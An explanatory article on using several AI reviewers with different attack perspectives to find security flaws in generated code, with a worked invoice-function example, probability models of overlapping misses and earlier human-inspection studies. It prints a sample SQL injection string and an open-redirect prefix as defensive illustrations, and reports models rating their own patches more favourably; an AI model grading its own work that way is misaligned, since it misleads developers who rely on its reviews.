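# Using Multiple AI Reviewers with Different Attack Perspectives to Find Security Flaws in Generated Code

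## The method and the problem it addresses

In multi-perspective AI code review, several AI models, or several runs of one model, search the same code for flaws, each instructed to look for a different kind of failure. Another model or a person then checks their reports and merges them into one list. Each model run that reads the code is called a reviewer, the kind of failure it looks for is its perspective, and the reviewers together form an ensemble. The method is a form of everyday code review, in which somebody reads a change before it enters a product. It is less formal than a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a stated scope and signs a report.

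A small example shows the idea. Say a developer runs a billing website and asks an AI model for a function that lets a logged-in customer look up an account's invoices by title. The model returns this Python code:

```python
@app.get("/accounts/<int:account_id>/invoices")
@login_required
def find_invoices(account_id):
    title = request.args.get("title", "")
    limit = int(request.args.get("limit", ""))
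    sql = (f"SELECT id, title, total FROM invoices "
           f"WHERE account_id = {account_id} AND title = '{title}' LIMIT {limit}")
    return jsonify([dict(row) for row in db.execute(sql)])
```

The function works. A customer who opens account 7 and asks for ten invoices titled "March" gets them. It also contains three flaws.

A reviewer with the injection perspective looks for places where a user's text can become a command. It would flag the `sql` lines because the code inserts `title` directly into the database query. If someone enters `' OR 1=1 --` as the title, the quotation mark ends the title early, `OR 1=1` adds a condition that is always true, and `--` turns the rest of the query into a comment, so the database returns every invoice it holds. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the title to the database separately from the command. The same reviewer would probably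 not flag `account_id` and `limit`, because the code has already converted both to whole numbers, which cannot contain a command.

The other flaws involve those two numbers. `account_id` comes from the web address. The `login_required` line checks that somebody is logged in, but nothing checks that account 7 is theirs, so a customer can change the 7 to an 8 and read a stranger's invoices. An access-control reviewer would report this but might say little about how the code assembles the query. A parameterised query would not fix the access flaw. A robustness reviewer looks at missing or malformed input, and would notice that converting `limit` to a whole number, which protects against injection, also makes the request fail when `limit` is blank, because `int("")` raises an error.

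A capable model with a general instruction to find problems might well report all three flaws in eight lines of code. The argument for narrow instructions is based on larger changes, where one reviewer has many more things to look for at once.

### From instructions to a second review

Two published descriptions of working systems show the steps in detail. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system the internet infrastructure company runs on its engineers' pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). The article does not distinguish generated code from code that people wrote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents its commercial service in *Code Review*.

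The first step is to choose the reviewers' perspectives. Cloudflare uses up to seven reviewers, each with its own area, such as security, performance, code quality or documentation. Security has only one reviewer, so that reviewer covers both injection and access control. Small changes get fewer reviewers, but any change to files that look security-related gets the full set.

Each reviewer then receives the code and its own instructions. Cloudflare's security reviewer is told to flag problems including injection, ways around permission checks, passwords left in the code and missing validation of untrusted input. It is also told what to ignore, such as theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions and problems in code that the change does not touch. Cloudflare says most of the value of its prompts comes from this second list. The reviewers can also open other files and search the codebase.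 That could show whether the invoice function is vulnerable, since an ownership check might be in another file that runs first.

The reviewers return candidate findings, which are claims that nobody has checked yet. Cloudflare requires its reviewers to use a fixed format with three severity levels so that software can sort the results.

Next, a model called the coordinator usually reads all the findings, merges duplicates and writes the final review. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, illustrate how much findings can overlap. They had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini write three Python scripts each, then asked the coding tool Claude Code to list up to five security problems per script. It listed five for every script, and merging reduced the 45 findings to 17 kinds of flaw. Merging can also discard real flaws. The injection finding and the ownership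 finding on the invoice function could both point to the `sql` lines, and a coordinator that matched findings by line number alone would treat them as duplicates and drop one.

Kahn and Hastings did not go on to the next step, validation, by confirming the findings by hand. Their statement that every script had exploitable flaws therefore rests on one AI reviewer, and one of the 17 kinds of finding is only unused code. A validator is a separate model, program or person that tries to confirm or disprove a candidate finding, whether by rereading the source, carrying out the attack or something in between. For the ownership flaw, it could log in as the owner of account 7 and request account 8. Anthropic's service checks candidates against the code's actual behaviour before merging them. Cloudflare's coordinator merges and filters findings in one pass, and checks the source when a finding is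 in doubt.

The report goes to the developer. Anthropic's service posts comments on the relevant lines and never blocks the change, while Cloudflare's coordinator can block it over a critical finding unless a person overrides the decision. The developer, or a model, then fixes the code, and the reviewers check it again because a fix can fail or introduce a new flaw. In *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026), single models tested on 59 vulnerabilities that a scanner had flagged produced correct patches in about 70% of cases. As an example of a new flaw, if the fix replaces a blank `limit` with "10" but drops the conversion to a whole number, the crash goes away, but `limit` becomes a second place where a user's raw text enters the query. On a second review, Cloudflare's coordinator receives its earlier findings, closes those the developer has fixed and repeats the rest.

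### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well an ensemble of reviewers performs. Precision is the share of its findings that are real, and recall is the share of known flaws that it finds. If an application has ten known flaws and the ensemble reports twelve findings, six of them real, precision is 50% (6 of 12) and recall is 60% (6 of 10). Adding a reviewer that contributes eight new findings, two of them real, raises recall to 80% but lowers precision to 40%, and the developer has twelve false positives to read through instead of six.

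Recall is harder to measure than precision because somebody has to know the flaws beforehand, and on everyday code nobody does. Precision falls when reviewers report flaws that don't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined whether models can judge if a program meets its stated requirements, which is a question of correctness rather than security. It found that detailed prompts may push models towards excessive fault-finding, so that they report errors in correct code. An instruction to look for injection could plausibly have the same effect, and one use for a list of things to ignore is to counter it.

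### How often generated code is flawed

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave the same 81 requests for Python code to seven AI tools: GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. The requests came from an existing research collection, and each was written to invite a particular security weakness without naming it. One is for a web page that opens the image named in the web address, which invites code that will open any file on the server. The tools produced 567 snippets, and the researchers counted only security flaws, of twelve kinds.

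It counted 995 flaws, of which 65% were high severity and 33% critical. CodeWhisperer did best, with at least one flaw in 73% of its snippets, compared with 85% to 90% for the other six tools.

Those rates need careful interpretation because the requests were likely to elicit insecure code, the snippets had no surrounding application, and no human programmers did the same tasks for comparison. The models also date from around 2024. About a quarter of the total comes from the tools often leaving on debug mode in Flask, a Python web framework. Debug mode is dangerous on a live site, but turning it off takes a one-word change.

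The researchers first looked for weaknesses with CodeQL, a static analysis tool that examines source code without running it. CodeQL turns the code into a database that records, among other things, how data moves through it, and then runs queries for known weaknesses. One query can follow text from a web request to a database command, the path that `title` takes in the invoice function. CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses, including SQL injection and missing authentication, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for those. GPT-4o supplied 436 of the 995 findings. The researchers checked the findings manually but give no precision figure for either method, so it is somewhat uncertain how many of the 436 are real.

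Newer models do better on some tests but still fail often. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent open-weight models 173 programming tasks and ran security tests on the generated code. Of the programs that worked, between 13.2% and 35.6% failed a security test on one set of tasks, and between 42.6% and 61.3% did on the other. Because the rates differ so much between the two sets, quoting any single rate for generated code could mislead.

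Different kinds of flaw also appear at very different rates. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) checked 3,700 generated snippets from five open models. It found that 11.5% broke its rule on database queries, while 79.1% broke its rule against passwords and keys written into the code. A reviewer that looked only for injection would have missed the more common problem. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) collected 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from the code of seven models but did not score security flaws separately.

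Asking for secure code in the prompt made little difference in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), which tested five models on 50 prompts. The instruction asked for security best practices and specifically for guards against integer overflow. The share of flawed programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and flaws in memory allocation, where the overflow warning should have helped most, hardly changed. A specific request can work better. When the Carleton researchers told watsonx to validate and sanitise the input for one task, a vulnerable seven-line function became a safer one of 36 lines. Since that is a single case, there is only mixed support in code writing for the idea behind perspectives, that a model does better when told which failure to think about.

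### What rules and tests leave over

Static analysis applies the same rules in the same way every time and costs little to run, but it checks only for what its rules cover. It would very likely catch the injection in the invoice function. But no general rule can establish that account 7 belongs to one customer and account 8 to another, because that depends on what the website is for. Blain and Noiseux report a much wider gap. Of 90 flaws in generated code for which their own scanner had found a triggering input, six standard tools together caught two. However, Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the scanner, and a large share of the flaws in their set are arithmetic overflows, which the scanner is built to find and most rule-based tools are not.

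Testing runs the code, so a failed test is strong evidence of a flaw, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. An ordinary test of the invoice function, in which a customer looks up their own invoices with a sensible limit, passes even when all three flaws are present. A test with a blank `limit` exposes the crash, and a test with two customers exposes the missing ownership check.

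AI reviewers can raise such cases without a rule or test written for them, but they may invent flaws and may give different answers from one run to the next. The approaches work well enough together. *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* reports gains in secure code of up to 47% over single models when several models were combined with static analysis, though it is unclear from that figure how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the analyser.

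### When a model reviews its own code

The simplest way to review generated code is to ask the model that wrote it, and this catches many flaws. Blain and Noiseux showed 89 proven flaws to the models that had produced them, and the models recognised 70 and missed 19 (21.3%). GPT-4o found 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large found all 17 of its own. The experiment contained no clean code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly. The result therefore measures recall but not precision.

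Han and colleagues describe one such miss by a Qwen model that had to write code to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Early in its reasoning, the model identified `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid, but its draft checked only for slashes and empty text. The model reread the draft, judged the check sufficient despite the omission, and delivered the code. An attacker could then enter a prefix such as `evil.com#` to send requests to a domain of their choice.

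One of two possible causes of this is favouritism, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that a model scores its own patch higher for correctness than the same patch under another model's name. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that models mostly cannot identify their own code when asked, and that the one clear preference for a model's own solutions disappeared under closer analysis. If both are right, a fresh session with no hint of authorship should remove much of the bias.

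The other cause is a shared blind spot, which a fresh session does not fix. If a model does not recognize a pattern as dangerous, it will write the pattern and later approve it. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) makes the same point about security hints that a model writes for itself, which cannot reveal a weakness the model does not recognize. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) adds that a reviewer with no statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. The missing ownership check is an example, because nothing in the function specifies who may see which invoices.

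### Three ways to make reviewers differ

*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes using several reviewers with different models and prompts to address such misses. Reviewers can differ in three ways, and studies often mix them.

Giving one model different instructions directs its attention to different failures. This can only bring out knowledge that the model already has but did not use, as with the `#` in the Qwen case. Using different models adds differences in training, but their errors still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, partly from multiple-choice questions, that models tend to make the same errors, more so when they share a developer or a base architecture and when they are individually accurate. Repeated runs of one model with the same instruction differ only through chance in how it generates text, so they help with flaws that the model catches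 some of the time. How much any extra reviewer adds depends on how often it misses the same flaws as the others, a relationship that can be stated exactly using probability theory.

A small experiment by Zietsman illustrates the second and third sources. Four AI reviewers, two of them built on Claude models, each reviewed five functions with planted errors five times. The errors violated domain-specific rules, so they concern correctness, not security. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require of jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this error in all five runs and the other three reviewers never did, so changing the model affected whether it was caught, but repeating the review did not. In a function about when the gas trading day begins, Amazon Q caught the error in two of five runs, so repetition would have helped there. No reviewer caught the violation of a rule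 on medical diagnosis codes in any of the twenty runs.

The experiment used only five hand-picked functions, so it can't show how common each pattern is. Cloudflare's system can't show this either, because it varies prompts and models together, as with its security and documentation reviewers. For the diagnosis codes, Zietsman proposes writing the rule down. In an earlier round of the experiment, comments in the code accidentally stated the trade rules, and the reviewer was checking the code against them. For the invoice function, it would serve the same purpose to add a sentence to the access-control reviewer's instructions saying that customers may see only their own accounts.

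## The probability argument for several different reviewers

Two reviewers that each find half of the flaws in a program may together find anything from half of them, if both find the same ones, to all of them, if each finds what the other misses. The total for a real pair depends on how much the reviewers tend to find the same flaws, and a short formula gives the exact relationship.

### The formula

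A model can report a flaw in one run and miss it in the next, so let p1 be the chance that one reviewer reports a given flaw, and p2 the chance that another reviewer does. Both vary from flaw to flaw. For example, an injection reviewer might have a 0.9 chance of reporting the `title` flaw in the invoice function and a 0.1 chance of reporting the missing ownership check.

On any one flaw, the reviewers miss with chances 1 − p1 and 1 − p2. If neither sees the other's output, the chance that both miss it is the product, (1 − p1)(1 − p2), which multiplies out to 1 − p1 − p2 + p1p2. A developer cares about the average of this over all the flaws in the code, and the only awkward part of that average is p1p2. Its average equals mean p1 times mean p2, plus a quantity called the covariance, Cov(p1, p2). The covariance is positive if the flaws that suit one reviewer tend to suit the other as well,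 negative if they tend to defeat the other, and zero if there is no such tendency. Putting this in and regrouping gives:

> Average chance that both miss = (1 − mean p1)(1 − mean p2) + Cov(p1, p2)

If two reviewers' strengths are unrelated, the probability that both miss a flaw is the product of their individual miss rates. For example, if each misses half of the flaws, together they miss a quarter. Positive covariance between their misses raises that figure, and negative covariance lowers it.

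Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for the case of similar reviewers while studying a different problem at NASA. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority's answer. But some inputs are harder to handle than others, so an input that makes one version fail will probably make another fail, even if the teams never meet. The usual calculation ignored this and assumed that the versions would fail independently, as hardware parts more or less do.

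The result applies to code review if we replace inputs with flaws and program failures with reviewer misses. On any given flaw, two reviewers of the same sort have the same p, so their covariance is the variance of p, which is zero if every flaw is equally easy to find and positive otherwise. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under the other. Overall, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

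Even a small gap of one point can become very large when failures are rare. In one hypothetical case, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions cuts failures about a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, it would cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold.

Programs written by AI agents show the same dependence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 such programs through a million test cases and found 429 cases in which versions failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar pattern with human programmers in the 1980s. The 2026 study tested correctness rather than security, and its agents wrote code rather than reviewing it.

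Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, added the case of deliberate difference, again for redundant programs. Teams that have to use different methods may struggle with different inputs. The covariance can then be smaller than the variance, or even negative. If it is negative, two programs fail together less often than if they failed independently. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) applies both models to AI-written programs and notes that experimental evidence on deliberate difference is scarce. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both results to the search for faults in a single program, which is the form used here. They thought real benefits from deliberate difference were more plausible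 in finding faults than in writing programs.

### A program with ten flaws

In this invented example, a program has five injection flaws and five logic flaws. A logic flaw is a place where the code breaks a rule about what should happen, like the missing ownership check. A generalist reviewer has a 0.5 chance of finding each flaw. An injection specialist has a 0.8 chance of finding each injection flaw and a 0.2 chance of finding each logic flaw, and a logic specialist has the reverse. The probabilities are chosen so that each reviewer, working alone, misses five flaws on average.

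Two generalists both miss a given flaw with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so on average they leave 2.5 of the ten flaws. With one specialist of each kind, every flaw is easy for one reviewer and hard for the other. Both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which leaves 1.6 flaws. Running the injection specialist twice leaves 0.2 of the five injection flaws (0.2 × 0.2 × 5) but 3.2 of the five logic flaws (0.8 × 0.8 × 5), for a total of 3.4.

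| Pair of reviewers | Covariance | Missed by both | Found by exactly one | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Injection specialist and logic specialist | −0.09 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Injection specialist run twice | +0.09 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

A third run of the injection specialist would bring its total down only to 2.6, still slightly worse than two generalists.

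Part of this advantage holds whatever the reviewers' chances of missing each flaw. The squared difference between two reviewers' chances cannot be negative, so a mixed pair misses no more flaws, on average, than the average of what each reviewer would miss if run twice. When the two doubled runs are equally good, the mixed pair beats both. Littlewood and Miller proved a similar rule for larger sets, which Littlewood and colleagues apply to fault finding. Under this rule, five runs shared among three methods should be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one. The rule assumes that the methods are equally effective, which may not hold for reviewers with different perspectives.

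### Where the simple numbers mislead

The example generously assumes that each specialist has a 0.8 chance of finding a flaw in its own area. If a specialist's chance outside its area is 0.2, it needs about 0.69 inside it for the mixed pair to match two generalists. A narrow instruction that made a model ignore logic flaws without making it better at finding injection flaws would make the review worse.

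The example also has a specialist for every kind of flaw. Suppose that two of the ten flaws were robustness problems, like the crash on a blank `limit`, and that each specialist had only a 0.2 chance of finding each one. The specialists would then miss 2.56 flaws and the generalists would still miss 2.5, so one gap in the list of perspectives removes the specialists' advantage.

The mix of flaws matters too. With nine injection flaws and one logic flaw, running the injection specialist twice leaves 1.0 flaws undetected on average, while the mixed pair still leaves 1.6. If one kind of flaw dominates a codebase, as hard-coded passwords and keys seem to in some generated code, a second review for that kind can catch more flaws than a review for another kind.

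Littlewood and colleagues used data from computer science students to test such calculations. The students examined two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults, none of them described as a security flaw. In the final data, 27 students had checked the code by reading it and 36 had tested it by running it. From the share of students who missed each fault, the researchers calculated the share of faults that pairs of students would miss. On one program, two checkers would miss 25.3% of the faults, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. The covariance was negative, so the mixed pair did better than the 21.7% predicted by assuming independence. On the other program the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did best, missing 19.9% against 23.5% for two checkers and 28.2% for two testers. Combining different kinds of reviewers can therefore help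 even when they have a slight tendency to miss the same faults.

The railway data also show a problem with the ten-flaw example, which treats all injection flaws as equally hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues made the same simplification when they sorted the faults into two classes and gave every fault in a class the same difficulty. This lowered their estimate of the share of faults missed by two checkers from 24.4% to 20.7%, but hardly changed their estimate for the mixed pair. Injection flaws presumably also range from blatant to obscure, so a real specialist run twice would probably miss more than 3.4 flaws.

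A more basic difficulty is that p may not be fixed for a given reviewer and flaw, but may depend on how many other flaws are in the file. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave models files containing one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities and scored them only on those vulnerabilities. On C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when a file held one and 39% when it held nine. Across most of the languages tested, models typically listed three or four of the nine and stopped. These models are now old, and newer ones may continue for longer. If newer models still stop early, that favours separate perspectives, since two generalists could both fill their short lists with the same conspicuous flaws, though the study did not test this.

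### False positives and voting

More reviewers can lower precision, because false positives keep accumulating after most real flaws have been found. Suppose each reviewer of the ten-flaw program also reports five nonexistent flaws, and no two reviewers report the same false one. A single reviewer finds five real flaws on average, so its precision is 50%. The two specialists together find 8.4 real flaws and report ten false ones, for a precision of about 46%. Seven reviewers, the most that Cloudflare runs on a change, would report 35 false positives and at most ten real flaws, so precision could not exceed about 22%.

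Filtering helps with this but takes effort. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compared several ways of finding vulnerabilities in individual functions. One of them, VulTrial, uses one model to report findings and three more to debate and filter them. It left the least to read, but a person still had to go through 3.3 findings for each of the 21 known vulnerabilities it found. Some of the findings that matched no known vulnerability may also have been real. When the researchers inspected 50 top-ranked findings from their own method, Creed, 23 matched known vulnerabilities and 14 more were real but unlisted. Precision was therefore 74%, compared with 46% if only the matches were counted.

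If reviewers invent flaws at random, keeping only the findings that two reviewers agree on removes most false positives, because they will seldom invent the same flaw. But this rule also discards real flaws, and it discards the most when the reviewers differ most. The average chance that both reviewers find a flaw is mean p1 times mean p2, plus the covariance. The specialists' negative covariance raises the chance that at least one of them finds a flaw, but lowers the chance that both do. In the ten-flaw program, two generalists agree on 2.5 real flaws on average, while two different specialists agree on only 1.6. Running the injection specialist twice keeps the most real flaws, 3.4 on average, but nearly all of them are injection flaws.

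The same reversal appears with three reviewers and a majority vote. Suppose three kinds of flaw are equally common, and each of three specialists has a 0.8 chance of finding a flaw of its own kind and a 0.2 chance of finding any other, for an average of 0.4. If one report is enough, the specialists catch 87% of the flaws, compared with 78% for three generalists who each have a 0.4 chance of finding any flaw. If two of the three must report a flaw, the specialists catch 30% and the generalists 35%. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a corresponding warning about redundant programs, that greater variety among three versions can make a majority vote less reliable.

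Adding more voters does not solve the problem either. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if most versions fail on some input, adding versions to the vote makes the group more likely to fail on it. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that a majority reports it falls from 20% with one reviewer to about 10% with three and 6% with five.

Agreement between reviewers also doesn't prove that a finding is real. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), a paper on systems that use AI models as validators, cites work on factual questions in which polling models could do no better than asking once and could amplify their shared misconceptions. Two reviewers with the same mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous would confirm each other's false positives. An ensemble of distinct perspectives should therefore keep every candidate finding and have a validator check each one on its merits.

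*The End of Code Review* proposes requiring consensus among several reviewers before they approve a change. Unlike in a majority vote, a single objection is enough to hold the change back. One specialist can therefore stop a flaw that the others missed, but one false positive can also hold back good code.

### Estimating what remains

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also suggest how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Software researchers first applied this method, called capture-recapture, to code and document inspection in 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

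Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 4 of the second's 10, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all flaws, its 12 findings imply a total of 30. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap (12 × 10 / 4 = 30). The reviewers have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain.

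El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain that this method assumes the inspectors find flaws independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, although one inspector may be better than the other. They simulated inspections to see which version of the method best helps a team decide whether to inspect a document again. They preferred the version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects for small numbers and here gives 27.6 instead of 30.

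Two different specialists break the assumption of equal difficulty in a way that makes the formula overestimate the number of flaws. In the ten-flaw program, each specialist finds 5 flaws on average and they share 1.6, so the formula gives 5 × 5 / 1.6, or about 15.6 flaws. They share few flaws because they look for different things, but in the formula a small overlap implies that many flaws remain. For two generalists, the formula gives the correct answer, 10. For the injection specialist run twice, it gives about 7.4, because both runs find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

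Ordinary inspections by people seem to resemble the doubled run. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, every version of the method was too inaccurate and substantially underestimated the number of flaws. A team could apply the method to each kind of flaw separately, which removes the bias in the ten-flaw program. On the injection flaws alone, the specialists find 4 and 1 on average and share 0.8, which gives the correct total of 5. But with an average overlap of only 0.8 flaws, many runs would have no overlap, and the estimate would require dividing by zero.

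False positives also distort the estimate. If two of the unshared findings on each side in the earlier example were not real, the counts would be 10 and 8, and the estimate would drop from 30 to 20. A team that uses the method should validate the findings first and treat the result from specialists as a rough upper figure at best.

### The long tail

Capture-recapture cannot count flaws that no reviewer has any real chance of finding, and Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that these matter most. He says serious vulnerabilities often sit behind long chains of unusual conditions, such as a rarely used error-handling branch or two operations that collide only under heavy load. A large program has too many possible paths for any checker to explore them all, so the defender stops when time or money runs out. If the checker has not found a flaw by then, it may never have reached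 it. An attacker with a stronger model, more computing power or a good hunch can search elsewhere. Future models may also find flaws in code that current models pass.

In the formula, the long tail consists of flaws for which every reviewer's p is near zero. If five reviewers each have a 1% chance of finding such a flaw, all five miss it 95% of the time. A hundred runs would all miss it 37% of the time, or about 90% of the time if the chance per run were 0.1%. More reviewers of the same kind would find the easier flaws but very few in the long tail.

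Tests of reviewers can hide this, because they score only flaws that somebody has already found. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) measured recall on 40 pull requests that had introduced vulnerabilities at one organisation. Bug bounty researchers, hired testers and the organisation's own engineers had found these vulnerabilities, and the study acknowledges that each source finds some kinds of flaw more than others. High recall on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer finds flaws in the tail.

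In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues describe an analysis of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults discovered would each have caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years. Faults that appear so rarely in ordinary use hardly matter for reliability, but an equally rare security flaw can matter a great deal because an attacker may be able to supply the triggering input on purpose.

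Livshits would rather enforce security rules while the model is writing the code. In constrained decoding, software limits what the model can output. For example, it can require every piece of user text to pass through a sanitising step before it reaches a web page. For flaws that a fixed rule can describe, this could give a stronger guarantee than any number of reviewers.

The best reply to the objection is that p depends on the reviewer as well as the flaw. For the missing ownership check, p might be near zero for every run of an injection reviewer and 0.8 for an access-control reviewer. If a new reviewer with a 50% chance of finding a flaw joins five that each had a 1% chance, the chance of missing it falls from 95% to about 48%. Matching that with the old reviewers would take 69 more runs. The objection is therefore much stronger against repeating a review than against adding a perspective.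 It remains just as strong for flaws that nobody has thought to look for.

Fixed rules also cannot catch a flaw like the missing ownership check unless someone supplies the site's own rules. Livshits sees a similar difficulty in formal verification, which checks code or text against a precise logical specification. One system he reviews, ARC, checks statements against written policies. When it approved a statement, it was right more than 99% of the time, but it approved only 15.6% of the valid ones. The rest would be rejected or have to wait for human review. He argues that developers who accept whatever an AI tool proposes are badly placed to do that review.

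Livshits is right that no number of clean reviews guarantees that code is secure. But the flaws an ensemble removes are probably the ones an attacker running the same public models would find first, and a defender can repeat the review whenever a stronger model comes out.

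## Earlier experiments with human inspectors and programmers

The covariance formula shows how much a team gains if its reviewers find different flaws, but not whether telling reviewers to look for different things leads them to find different flaws. Software engineers began testing this on people in the 1990s. Most of their experiments used requirements documents, which describe what a program must do, rather than code. People had written all of these documents, and the researchers counted faults of every kind without scoring security separately.

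### Reading as a tester, designer or user

In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads a document as one of the people who will later work from it. The inspector follows a written procedure, called a scenario, which requires them to produce something from the document and answer questions as they do so. Inspectors acting as testers devise tests for each requirement, those acting as designers draw up a high-level design, and those acting as users write a manual.

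One of the five questions in the tester's scenario is whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. For example, one page of a cash machine's requirements might require the machine to return a card after three wrong PINs, while another page requires it to keep the card. Someone skimming the document could easily miss the contradiction, but a tester who has to write down the expected result will probably notice it.

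Basili, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested the technique on professional developers at NASA, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 others in 1995. Each developer read four documents containing planted faults. Two were general documents, for a cash machine (29 faults) and a parking garage (27 faults), and two came from NASA's flight software (15 faults each). On the first day, the developers read two of the documents using NASA's usual method, which relied on a list of known concerns. On the second day, they learned one of the three perspectives and used it to read the other two.

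The developers worked alone, so the researchers simulated teams afterwards by pooling the findings of three developers at a time. Each perspective team had one developer per perspective. The researchers averaged the results over every possible team, and the table shows the share of planted faults found.

| Documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, perspective | Team of three, usual method | Team of three, perspectives |
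|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| NASA, 1994 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| General, 1995 | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| NASA, 1995 | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

The perspective teams did better in all four comparisons, but chance could easily explain the 1994 result on the NASA documents (p = 0.43). The evidence is strongest for the general documents in 1995. The researchers tried all 3,003 ways of dividing those readers into two groups, and only one gave the perspective teams a bigger advantage than the real division. For individual readers, only this comparison showed a statistically significant difference.

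Teams may score higher because each reader finds more faults, so a better team score does not prove that the perspectives found different ones. If three readers each find 24.6% of the faults, independently of one another, together they find 57%, and at 32.1% each they find 69%. Better individual reading could therefore account for about 12 of the 14 points that the teams gained on the general documents in 1995. By the same rough calculation, it could account for about half of the six-point gain on the NASA documents that year.

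Everyone used the usual method first, so practice could also have produced some of the improvement. Basili and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a control group without the training would have helped. The Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015), a blog post named after the paper, reanalysed the original data and found that readers caught a larger share of the faults in the first document they read each day. The general documents came second on the first day and first on the second day, which would have inflated the scores for perspective-based reading on the documents where it did best. In the blog's statistical model, the technique made no noticeable difference to how many faults individuals found. The model did not cover teams, whose performance the technique is meant to improve.

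### Whether the perspectives find different faults

Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested the assumption directly in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*. They gave 30 students at Lund University, ten per perspective, either the cash machine document or the parking garage document. Students found about a quarter of the faults on average, much like the NASA developers, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results.

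Readers using the three perspectives did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, how quickly they found them or which faults they found. The p-values for which faults they found were 0.65 on the cash machine document and 0.91 on the garage document. The students found 24 different faults in each document, including 10 that readers from all three perspectives found. On the garage document, the number of readers who found each fault correlated between perspectives at 0.46 to 0.60, so a fault that was easy to find from one perspective tended to be easy to find from the others.

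The published record of which student found which fault allows a more direct comparison. On the garage document, pairs of students with the same perspective found an average of 11.3 of the 30 listed faults, and pairs with different perspectives found 11.4, so mixing perspectives made almost no difference. The cash machine record is less reliable because it shows no faults for a student who found 13 according to another table in the paper.

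A small experiment can miss a real difference, so Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to see what theirs could detect. They concluded that it would reliably detect an effect of perspective if readers' chance of finding the kind of fault their perspective targeted was more than 0.3 higher than their chance of finding other faults. But the simulation had ten readers per perspective on each document and the experiment had only five, so the experiment was less sensitive than they concluded. It would probably still have detected a difference as large as the 0.6 between the specialists in the ten-flaw program.

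The result applies to these three perspectives and these scenarios. A tester, a designer and a user may all notice the same vague sentence, but a reviewer looking for injection and one looking for missing permission checks have less reason to notice the same lines of code.

### Looking for one kind of fault

In a related technique, defect-based reading, each reader looks for a particular class of fault, which is closer to how developers instruct AI reviewers. One version had separate scenarios for inconsistent data types, safety properties, and missing or ambiguous information. Basili and colleagues report that in the first experiment, readers with a scenario did about 35% better than readers with a checklist or no guidance. The scenario readers found more of the faults their scenario targeted and no fewer of the others.

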